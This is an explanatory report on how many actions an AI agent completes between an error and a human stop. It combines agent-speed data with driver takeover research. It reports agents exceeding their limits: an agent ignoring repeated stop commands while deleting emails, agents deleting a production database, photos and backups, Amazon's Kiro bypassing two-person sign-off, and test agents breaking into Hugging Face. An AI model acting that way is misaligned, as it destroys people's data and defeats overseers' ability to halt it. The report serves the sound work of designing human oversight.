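# Human reaction time and the actions an AI agent completes before it is stopped

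## The steps between an agent's error and a human stop

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, in a loop. It does not wait for a person between actions, so it keeps acting after it makes a mistake. To stop it, someone has to notice the mistake, decide to stop the agent, and get the stop command to the software that runs it. Each step takes time, during which the agent can complete more actions. How many it completes depends on how quickly people notice and respond and how quickly the agent acts. Researchers have mostly measured these two speeds separately.

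Research on how people supervise automated systems is much older than AI agents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of it in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Those supervisors were mostly trained operators of machines with a fixed set of functions, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes in a study of 695 reported incidents. The person in charge of an AI agent is often an ordinary user who has given it an open-ended task in plain language.

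### An agent that deletes the wrong files

Suppose a researcher asks a coding agent to free disk space by removing temporary files from a project folder, and the agent starts deleting her measurement data instead. The language model only writes text, so a program called the harness carries out the deletions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions that draws mainly on building one harness, describes how this program works. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out any actions the reply specifies and returns the result, repeating these steps until the work is done. It also checks permissions and handles a stop.

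A tool call is one request by the model to run a tool, here a command that deletes a file. Its effects are the changes it makes outside the agent. One call can have one effect or many, because a command can delete a single file or a folder of a thousand. A step is one request to the model plus the tool calls in its reply, which may include several deletions. A turn is all the steps from the researcher's message until the harness returns control to her. Joshi's own harness allows about 100 steps before it ends a turn.

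A stop is a person's command that the agent cease acting. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, Perez (2026) argues that such provisions rarely specify who may press the button, when, or what counts as a safe state afterwards. He also warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, which would affect any count of the agent's actions.

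The literature on agents also uses "interrupt" for events that don't end the agent's work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an interrupt is a pause in which the agent asks a person to approve something. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for web-navigation agents, an interruption is a user changing their request mid-task. The researcher could likewise correct the agent without stopping it by typing "leave the data folder alone" while the deletions go on. Depending on the harness, her message would join the running turn at its next step or wait for the next turn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing as separate powers that human operators should have.

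### The timeline

Five moments mark the way from the first wrong deletion to the end of all the work.

| Moment | In the example | Interval that ends here |
|---|---|---|
| The erroneous action starts | The harness runs the first command that deletes measurement data | None: the clock starts |
| The person notices | The researcher sees the name of a data file scroll past | Detection time, D |
| The person issues the stop | She presses the stop key | Response time, R |
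| The harness starts nothing new | The harness accepts the stop and launches no further command | Delivery time, S |
| The last launched work ends | A deletion that was already running finishes or dies | None |

Detection depends mostly on what information reaches the person. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer picks up cues until the evidence justifies intervening. Monitoring takes up D, while the assessment, decision and key press take up R. The boundary between D and R is not sharp, because the researcher may find a file name odd and read two more lines before feeling sure.

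People who notice a problem do not always stop it. Perez describes an accident before dawn on 27 February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and the steps trapped him. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button until a transit employee halted the escalator. The man died ten days later. The hazard was in plain view, and the button required no permission. A user who sees an agent do something strange has extra reasons to hesitate, because the action may be part of a plan she has not understood and stopping it may leave the job half done.

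Delivery, the technical step, depends partly on how often the harness checks for a stop. It can check once per step, which adds little overhead but can let a tool call run after the stop is sent, or before every tool start and model request. Joshi's rule is that a sound harness starts no tool and sends no model request after it accepts a stop. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which a director of alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox and sent it repeated stop commands from her phone, without effect. She had to get to her computer and terminate the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Her D and R were presumably short, but S lasted until she reached the computer. The Singapore document recommends building shutdown outside the agent's reasoning loop, as a system privilege, so that halting does not depend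 on how the model responds to a message.

The last row of the table is separate because a command can keep running after a stop that was meant to end it. Joshi found that a 30-second command ran to completion after Ctrl-C.

Reported failures occur at every point on this timeline. Of the 695 incidents collected by Wang and colleagues, 152 involved an error that nobody noticed before it affected later actions or other people. In 60, a person could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of these involved agents working with high autonomy. In 42, an attempt to stop the system or hand it over to a human failed to restore control. These categories can overlap. The collection includes only incidents that reached public databases, so we can't use these counts to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

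### Counting the actions

The number of actions an agent completes after its error and before all its work has ended, its actions before halt, follows from the intervals:

N = r(D + R + S) − c + k

Here r is the rate at which the agent's actions start. The harness keeps launching actions throughout D + R + S, so r(D + R + S) actions start between the error and the moment the stop takes effect. The term c subtracts actions that started but that the harness cancelled before they had any effect, such as a deletion command killed in time. The term k adds actions that start after the harness has accepted the stop, because helpers (further agents that the first one launched), queues or background processes keep running on their own. The rate r includes helpers that are busy before the stop, so it is the sum of all the agents' rates.

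The formula does not include the time the last command takes to finish. That command started before the stop took effect, so the rate term already includes it. A slow last command delays the final value of N but does not change it.

In an invented example, the agent starts 20 actions a minute, or one every three seconds. The researcher takes 30 seconds to notice the error because she is reading something else, then 3 seconds to press the key, and the harness takes 1 second to stop the agent. No actions are cancelled or continue after the stop, so c and k are zero. The agent keeps starting actions for 34 seconds, so N is 34/3, or about 11. Detection time accounts for ten of these actions, response time for one, and delivery time for a third of one. Pressing the key twice as fast would reduce N by half an action.

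The damage need not be proportional to N, the number of actions, because one or two actions can cause all of it. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, together with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds.

The simple formula also assumes a steady pace. Where the rate changes, the product gives way to an integral:

N = ∫ r(t) dt − c + k

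Time t runs from 0, the start of the erroneous action, to D + R + S. N can differ greatly from the steady-rate estimate. Suppose the same invented agent averages 20 actions a minute but does them in bursts, one a second for 20 seconds and then none for 40 while the model composes its next reply. If the first deletion of a burst is wrong, all 20 happen before the agent stops. If the last deletion is wrong, the researcher's 34 seconds fall within the pause and N is 1. The steady-rate formula gives 11 in both cases. Measured rates for real agents are therefore most useful when reported with the spacing of the actions.

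### Watching, looking in, and nobody there

Detection time depends above all on where the person is. Someone who watches the agent continuously can be quick. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), a study of how well people read a robot's intentions, 33 participants spoke a stop command when the robot began a wrong action. The command came an average of 5.52 seconds after the start of the software function behind the action with one design of the robot's eyes, and 4.66 seconds with another. Individual times ranged from 2.38 to 12.73 seconds. These times include both D and R, since nobody can see when a participant noticed the error. The participants had only one robot to watch, and a list of commands scrolling down a screen may well be a poorer cue.

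Watching an agent also helps only if the screen shows its actions. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

When a person checks on an agent only from time to time, an error goes unnoticed until the next look. If errors are equally likely at any moment, that wait is on average half the gap between two looks, and at worst the whole gap. With a look every ten minutes and the invented agent's 20 actions a minute, the agent would complete about 100 actions on average before the researcher looked. Users may also not know that a choice matters to them until they see the agent make it. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who had not said which brand of toothpaste they wanted and realised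 that it mattered only when they saw the agent's intermediate choices. The same study found that some users stopped an agent before it had done anything wrong, especially where a mistake would be unrecoverable. Such a stop keeps N at zero, but it requires somebody who is following closely.

When nobody is present, D lasts until someone comes back or the harm reaches someone who complains. Joshi's harness separates watched turns from unwatched ones, which a schedule or another agent may have started. It counts a turn as watched if a person is present to answer questions, even if they only look in now and then. In an unwatched turn, any action that would need a person's permission must be refused immediately, so this precaution does not depend on a human stop.

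Perez gives the largest example of an absent supervisor. In July 2026 some 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's own defences detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its agents four days later. Often there may be no stop at all. In a set of 1,213 incidents of AI harm, Perez found no stop in roughly eighty percent. Two language models classified the incidents, and the set covers AI systems in general, so the share is only a rough guide to agents.

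### Stopping and approving

An approval comes before the action. The harness holds the tool call, shows it to the person and runs it only if they approve. A slow answer only delays the work, because the deletion can't start until the person approves it. If a researcher takes ten minutes to answer, her data stays intact while she decides. If she had to stop a deletion already under way, the same ten minutes would be added to D or R, and the agent would keep deleting throughout.

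Human approval in advance suits actions that a person could not stop in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends it for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending emails or making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web.

Requiring human approval can fail to stop an agent's error because people usually say yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting its own product, and the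 testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at risk, so 13.6% may understate how often careful developers refuse such commands. These limitations do not explain the decline over a session as easily.

An approval can also be missing or meaningless. Wang and colleagues describe Kiro, an agent at Amazon that inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off for changes to live systems. The agent took an AWS service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

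On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its paid plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the earlier default was to ask the user before running commands or modifying files. Many users had already moved away from approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a company study in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one and interrupted more often, while The Decoder reads the same study as showing that they do not intervene much more often. The researcher would have been asked before the first wrong deletion under the old default, but under the new one a deletion that the classifier wrongly allows runs without a question, and she can only notice it and stop the agent.

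The two controls interact when a person presses stop while an approval question is still on the screen. Joshi's rule is that the stop must withdraw the question. Otherwise, a late click on "allow" runs the command after the stop and increases k by one.

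## How fast agents act

The agent in the invented example started 20 actions a minute at an even pace. Most real agents are slower on average, but they work in bursts, and a single call can do many things. The right value for r, the rate in the formula, depends on the kind of agent, its settings and what counts as an action.

### What sets the pace of a step

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the announcement of a fast coding model, estimates how long a task takes by adding the time spent reading new input, writing output, running tools, and sending messages over the network. Writing time is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the output divided by the number the model writes per second. Reasoning makes the output longer because the model writes out its working before it names an action.

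*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed the model and its tools in everyday work, from the logs of 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The logs cover about 357,000 steps and 433,000 tool calls, and the most used models were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds and the tools took 0.1 seconds. The averages were much higher, at 11.5 seconds for the model and 16.8 seconds for the tools, because a few calls were very slow. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls and 85% of tool running time.

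The model writes very little text in its 4.9 seconds. The median step produced 214 tokens, because the model stops writing each time it calls a tool. Reasoning accounted for about 41% of what Codex's models wrote. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex also waits 3.1 seconds a step for the first token to appear. That wait grows as a session gets longer, from about 1.5 seconds with 12,000 input tokens to 2.9 seconds near 185,000.

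The harness adds its own delay to each tool call. For Codex the median delay was 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred was delayed by 10 seconds or more. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the longest delays are commands waiting for approval, and they recommend faster automatic approval to shorten them. The wait for approval is also when a person supervising the agent can refuse a command.

### Coding agents

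The agents in these logs made an average of 2.6 tool calls a minute over 2,783 hours of work. For about half of those hours, though, the agent was waiting for a command that ran for over a minute, and it usually started nothing new in the meantime. A step with median model and tool times takes about 5 seconds, which makes about 12 steps a minute, and most steps contain one call. This rate is approximate because medians don't add up exactly. Deleting a file is quick, so the researcher whose agent deletes her measurements should expect about 12 calls a minute rather than 2.6.

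Faster models raise this figure, though by less than their advertised speeds suggest. Zhu and colleagues measured medians of 47 tokens a second for Claude and 34 for Codex including the initial wait, and 61 for Codex once output began. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed more than 1,000 for Codex-Spark, a smaller model. In August, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) gave up to 750 for a full-size model available to selected customers. Er was writing for Cerebras, whose chips run the model. *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report of 5 November, gives up to 300 for GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast in Codex, as much as eight times the standard speed. These three advertised speeds are the sellers' own maximum figures.

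The median Codex step writes 184 tokens. At 61 tokens a second, this takes 3 seconds on top of the 3.1-second wait, so the step takes about 6 seconds before any tool runs. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes only a quarter of a second, but the step still takes 3.4 seconds, so a twelvefold increase in writing speed makes the agent less than twice as fast. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation says the setting makes Claude Opus 5.5 write up to 2.5 times faster but does not speed up the time to the first token.

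The other delays are shrinking too. Alongside Codex-Spark, OpenAI reported that it had halved the time to the first token and cut the overhead of each round trip between the user's machine and its servers by 80%. These changes are meant to benefit all its models. OpenAI has also opened a service, the Decisions API, that picks from a list of options instead of writing a reply. According to 凤凰网, it makes these choices about ten times faster than OpenAI's ordinary interface, and one of its intended uses is choosing an agent's next action.

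### Agents that click through screens

Some agents operate a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the agent takes a screenshot, reasons, acts, sleeps for a fixed time and starts again. The paper's system, NightWatch, adds a small model that monitors the screen between screenshots. In one of the paper's examples, from November 2026, an agent playing a colour-matching game took 5.8 seconds to produce a click. By then the squares had rotated, and the click meant for cyan would have landed on orange.

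Agents can be even slower over whole tasks. On 100 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, an agent running Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash without NightWatch took 666 seconds per task. Of that time, 197 seconds were spent outside the model's own generation, at 6.9 seconds per step. These figures imply about 29 steps per task and 23 seconds per step, or 2.6 steps per minute. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) explains that many of these agents are slow because they call large models to plan, judge and reflect at every step, and because they try things that fail and then have to recover.

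Part of the delay is deliberate. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed the software around the model and found that a click in one test environment, Gym-Anything, took 2.8 seconds, of which 2.1 were fixed waits. Without the two-second sleep after the action, the click would take 0.8 seconds. Su and colleagues found sleeps ranging from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts, so one line of configuration can greatly change how fast the same model acts. Instead of sleeping for a fixed time, NightWatch checks whether the screen has settled. This cut the time spent outside generation by a third, while the share of tasks solved stayed about the same.

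Researchers are also reducing the model's share of the delay. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports a controller with a median delay 85.5% shorter than Agent S3's. For phones, *GUI-JEPA* (2026) reports under 0.1 seconds of model time per step for a system that generates no text, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for a conventional model with seven billion parameters. A desktop agent with 0.1 seconds of model time and the 0.8 seconds of unavoidable handling per step could click about 66 times a minute. This projection combines figures from two different systems, and nobody has measured an agent clicking that fast.

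An agent that clicks slowly gives its user more time to step in, but the delay also causes mistakes. In the OSWorld runs without NightWatch, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps, though most of those changes were harmless. By a stricter measure that looks only at the spot where the agent was about to act, 1.2% of actions were affected. The delay can still determine whether an agent succeeds when the screen moves a lot. On the Moving Balloon task, Chen and Wang raised success from 0% to 100% by updating the pending click, without changing the response time.

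### Work that runs side by side

An agent can also do more per minute without any step getting faster, because the model may request several tool calls in one reply and the harness can run them at the same time. This is still uncommon. Steps in the logs of Zhu and colleagues averaged 1.2 calls, and only about one in a hundred had four or more. They would like to see more calls per step, since every switch between model and tools takes time.

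A command can also run in the background while the model moves on to its next step. Helper agents raise the rate further, because each runs its own loop of steps. If a main agent and five helpers each make 12 calls a minute, r is 72. OpenAI says Codex is moving in this direction, with sub-agents doing longer work in the background and tasks spread over many models at once. Helpers also fit more work into the same minutes, so the length of a turn is a poorer guide to how much happened in it.

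When an agent runs a script, the model's speed no longer limits how fast it acts. The model writes a loop once, in a few seconds, and the computer repeats it as fast as the disk or database allows. At one millisecond per file, a thousand deletions take one second, and a person could interrupt them partway only by luck. The figures for tokens and steps don't apply to this case.

### How long a turn lasts

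The formula is for an agent that keeps going until somebody stops it, but most turns end sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code from when it started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it may have fallen because the user base had doubled and people had gone back from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

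Zhu and colleagues' logs, which run to June 2026, have a similar median but a much heavier tail. The two columns below rank turns separately, so the turn with 113 calls may not be the one that lasted 44 minutes.

| | Length of turn | Tool calls in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 38 seconds | 2 |
| Average | 4.3 minutes | 10.8 |
| 90th percentile | 6.4 minutes | 30 |
| 99th percentile | 43.9 minutes | 113 |

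Among these 43 developers, who used agents for research work, about one turn in a hundred ran as long as the longest one in a thousand among Anthropic's users. Anthropic's figures cover everyone who used the product interactively, including beginners. The two groups are closer in their average number of calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, found around 10 actions per prompt, and sometimes over 100. Prompts from novices led to about 5 actions and prompts from experts to about 12.

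If a user starts a turn and checks on it ten minutes later, more than nine times in ten the turn will be over, and it will be too late to stop any actions that followed a mistake. After an error, the agent can make at most the calls remaining in that turn. The earlier example, in which the agent takes about 100 actions before a check at ten minutes, would require a turn near the 99th percentile.

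The average turn is a poor guide to the turns where mistakes happen, because mistakes are concentrated in longer turns. Half of all turns contain two calls or fewer, and together these hold at most 9% of all calls. If every call is equally likely to go wrong, at least nine in ten errors happen in the other half. Running time is also uneven, with the longest 1% of turns taking up at least a tenth of the total.

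In Anthropic's February study, users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The share of sessions in which every action was approved automatically also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Only some interruptions were attempts to stop an error. In 32% of them the user supplied missing context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

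### Calls, effects and irreversible effects

The number of calls an agent makes doesn't measure how much damage it does. An agent can read a hundred files in 100 calls without changing anything, while a single command that deletes a table of customer records may remove a company's whole customer list.

Logs of tool names don't show what each call did. The most common tool in Zhu and colleagues' logs runs a command, and the same entry could mean listing a folder or erasing it. Some calls don't start anything. About a quarter of the Codex calls they timed used a tool that waits for an earlier command or interrupts it. An agent that checks a slow command every few seconds would have a high call count without starting anything new.

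It makes more sense to separately count tool calls, effects, and effects that nobody can undo with the means at hand. The examples below are invented.

| What the agent does | Tool calls | Effects | Irreversible effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads 100 files | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits 10 files, with earlier versions saved | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Sends 20 emails with one script | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Deletes a table of 50,000 rows that has no backup | 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

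Any count of effects needs a stated unit, since the last row could equally be counted as one deleted table. The most useful unit is probably the thing somebody would have to restore, such as a file, a database row or a payment. Whether an effect is irreversible depends as much on the surroundings as on the action, since a deletion can be undone if there is a backup. Reading a file can matter too, if a later call sends a password from it to a stranger, but the effect is then the sending. The formula works with any of the three counts, provided r, c and k all use the same one.

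The one large measurement of irreversible actions comes from Anthropic, which had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. Of these, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is one call in 125, or about one every ten minutes for an agent making 12 calls a minute. The rate varies with the kind of work. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where much of the work is easy to undo, while an agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible with almost every message. Anthropic couldn't tell which calls were only tests. The figure counts calls, so a script that emails 20 customers appears in it once.

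The mix of agent actions may be shifting towards those with outside effects. In Anthropic's June study, the share of sessions spent mainly on operating software, which includes deploying it and running live systems, grew from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026.

### Rates to calculate with

The rates below are per minute for a single agent, counting tool calls for coding agents and screen actions for agents that click.

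| Agent | Low | Typical | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 2.6, all calls over all working time (Zhu and colleagues) | 12, at the median step (Zhu and colleagues) | About 60, estimated from Zhu and colleagues and Er |
| Computer-use agent | 2.6, whole desktop tasks (Su and colleagues) | 7, a 5.8-second click (Su and colleagues) plus 2.8 seconds of handling (*cua-speedrun*) | About 66, estimated from *GUI-JEPA* and *cua-speedrun* |

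The high figure for coding agents assumes a step with four calls, each as long as a median Codex reply. At 750 tokens a second, the model writes all four in 1 second after a 3.1-second wait, so four calls start about every 4 seconds. An agent might keep up this rate for a burst of similar small jobs, but is unlikely to sustain it for an hour. The typical figure for computer-use agents is the least reliable in the table because it combines a single click from one system with the handling time of another. For scripts, the number of effects per call matters more than any rate given here, and that number has to come from the system the script acts on.

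## How long drivers take to resume control from an automated car

The number of actions an agent completes before someone stops it depends on the agent's rate and on how long the person takes, which includes their response time, R. The closest large body of measurements comes from automated driving, where researchers have timed people taking control back from a machine in more than a hundred experiments. Many of these drivers were in much the same position as someone supervising an agent, because the machine was doing the work while they read, typed or looked on.

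### The request and the time budget

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and must be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3 (conditional automation), the system also monitors the road. The driver may read or watch a film, but has to take over when the system reaches a situation it can't handle, such as missing lane markings, and issues a takeover request. The request may be a sound, a message on the dashboard, a vibration or a combination of these.

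Takeover time is the time between the car's request that the driver take control and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the car would reach its limit, or hit the obstacle, if it kept its speed and lane. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 233 metres in a 7-second budget.

Nearly all the measurements come from simulators. The participant lets the car drive, often while doing a set task such as reading or a memory exercise. The participant then receives a request to take over, for example because two crashed vehicles are blocking the lane, and the computer records the steering and pedal inputs. Researchers most often count the driver as having taken over once the wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved past 10%. These thresholds are meant to separate a deliberate input from a hand settling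 on the wheel. Some researchers instead count any input, and others use the acceleration of the steering wheel, so two studies can report different times for the same behaviour.

### Averages from simulators and test cars

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one experimental condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

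Both ends of the range are group averages, so individual drivers varied more widely. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds on average.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without any emergency, such as a planned exit from a motorway. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system. Those who were reading responded more slowly and their times varied more. Takeover times were substantially longer than in earlier research. Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, also report simulator data from 26 drivers, probably the same ones. The median takeover took 4.56 seconds, the fastest 1.97 and the slowest 25.75.

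Drivers have resumed control faster in real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues gathered from four vehicle manufacturers. The mean time for each manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from Zhang and colleagues.

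Differences between the drivers may explain much of the gap. Google's professional test drivers averaged 0.84 seconds over 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads, according to Eriksson and colleagues. Someone whose job is to watch an experimental car expects it to fail. An ordinary user of a coding agent is probably more like the simulator participants, who had something else to do.

### Why the slowest drivers matter

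Takeover times are right-skewed. Most drivers respond within a few seconds and a few take much longer, but nobody can respond in much less than about a second. A crash becomes likely when a driver takes longer than the time available, so the risk depends on how many drivers are that slow. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to plan for the range of times as well as the average.

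Liang and colleagues list a group of young drivers who were reading when the car asked them to take over, and who took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, the skewed shape that Eriksson and colleagues assumed for their own data, then roughly half of such drivers would respond within 3.2 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 7 seconds and one in a hundred more than 9.6. Researchers often allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, which is almost twice this group's mean but still too short for one driver in twenty. The true share would be smaller, because these drivers were under little time pressure and would presumably have hurried with only 7 seconds.

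Zhang and colleagues caution that accidents may come from even rarer cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages can't be used to set a safe time budget. In their data, groups with slower averages also vary more (the correlation between mean and standard deviation is 0.82). The published means are somewhat too low because they leave out participants who never reacted.

If an agent acts at a steady rate, the average number of actions it completes during R depends only on the mean response time. The median would give too low a count, since the mean was about 1.12 times the median in the 14 studies that reported both. The chance that the agent reaches a particular action before it is stopped, such as overwriting the only backup, depends on the whole distribution of response times. If the agent is ten seconds away from that action, only the slowest responders will be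 too late to prevent it.

### What makes a takeover slower

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effects below from experiments that compared two conditions within the same study. Each number is the average difference in mean takeover time between the two conditions.

| Slower condition | Compared with | Extra time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request by visual signal only | Sound or vibration | 1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
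| Longer time budget | Shorter time budget | 1.35 s | More than five studies |
| Holding a device | No handheld device | 1.33 s | More than five studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s | More than five studies |
| No request, only the event | Request | 0.58 s | More than five studies |
| Request comes unexpectedly | Driver can anticipate it | 0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
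| Other traffic | Empty road | 0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Visual task, hands free | No task | 0.29 s | More than five studies |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have a larger time budget, even though their reflexes don't depend on how far away the obstacle is. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take the wheel, so a takeover time measured with a generous budget partly reflects how long the driver chose to take. Goodridge, Gonçalves and colleagues consider the effect of the time budget much clearer than that of mental workload, which slowed drivers in some studies and not in others.

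Holding a phone or tablet slows the takeover mostly because the driver has to put it down. Moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than noticing the request and understanding it. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no clear effect on takeover time.

Drivers take longer to decide in heavier traffic, because they have to look around before braking or changing lane. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues include, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium and 3.52 in heavy. A phone conversation added less time than the traffic did, with times of 2.76, 3.70 and 3.66 seconds.

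Fatigue probably slows drivers too, but how much is unclear. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness in their main analysis because few studies recorded it, and their estimate for closed eyes comes from a handful of experiments. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which long passive monitoring can cause even in a person who isn't sleepy. Somebody who has watched an agent's commands scroll past for two hours could well be fatigued in this sense.

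### The spare time drivers need

A driver who has just touched the brake still has to avoid the obstacle. Designers therefore give drivers a takeover buffer, which is the part of the time budget beyond the expected takeover time:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

Liang and colleagues estimated the buffer in ten experiments by subtracting the typical takeover time from the time budget each study recommended. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so drivers began to steer or brake after less than a third of the recommended time. The buffer gives drivers time to finish the manoeuvre and steady the car, and protects those who are slower than expected. In a separate experiment with buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions within the researchers' limit.

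The 6-second figure is uncertain. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was the longest or only one the researchers had tried, so a longer budget might have done better. One study recommended 15 seconds, and without it the mean buffer would fall to about 5.3 seconds. In all ten experiments, however, the recommended buffer was longer than the takeover time.

Giving drivers more time to take over isn't always better. Liang and colleagues propose that takeovers improve as the time budget grows, up to a point, and then slowly worsen because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The general shape of this curve is still a hypothesis. The best time budget also depends on speed. One study found 7 seconds suitable between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

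### Ready hands and an understood situation

ISO 21959, the international standard for these measurements, ends takeover time at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean that the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or a button pressed, while others measure until the driver makes a meaningful steering or braking input. Liang and colleagues chose the second reading, citing studies in which the time to physical readiness hardly changed between situations, perhaps because returning the hands to the wheel is close to a reflex. Zhang and colleagues also accepted studies that timed a button press, so their average combines both kinds of measurement.

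A driver's takeover time doesn't show whether they have understood the situation. In one of the early experiments, drivers given 7 seconds to take over did so after 2.89 seconds on average, but they were poorly aware of the traffic around them. Zhang and colleagues describe other experiments in which drivers given little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of panic.

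The distinction between taking control and understanding the situation also applies to agents, but the consequences differ. A driver who grabs the wheel without looking may steer into the next lane. A user who stops an agent before understanding what it is doing will often lose only a few minutes of work, and can read the log after the agent has stopped. Understanding matters more if the user wants to redirect the agent while it runs. Stopping without understanding is also risky when the agent is halfway through a job that shouldn't be left incomplete, such as moving a database.

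### What changes on real roads

Eriksson and colleagues tested 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on English motorways. A voice and a display prompted the drivers to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds, and the researchers had told them to comply only when it felt safe. The median time to resume control was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The slowest takeover on the road took 15.41 seconds.

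Road conditions may not account for the whole 1.5-second difference. Simulator drivers could resume control only by pressing a button on a central screen, while the Tesla drivers could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers also had extra driver training and a safety driver sitting next to them. Even so, the times from the two settings correlated strongly once the researchers matched drivers by age, sex and experience. They concluded that simulators are good at showing the direction and relative size of an effect, but less dependable for the absolute number of seconds.

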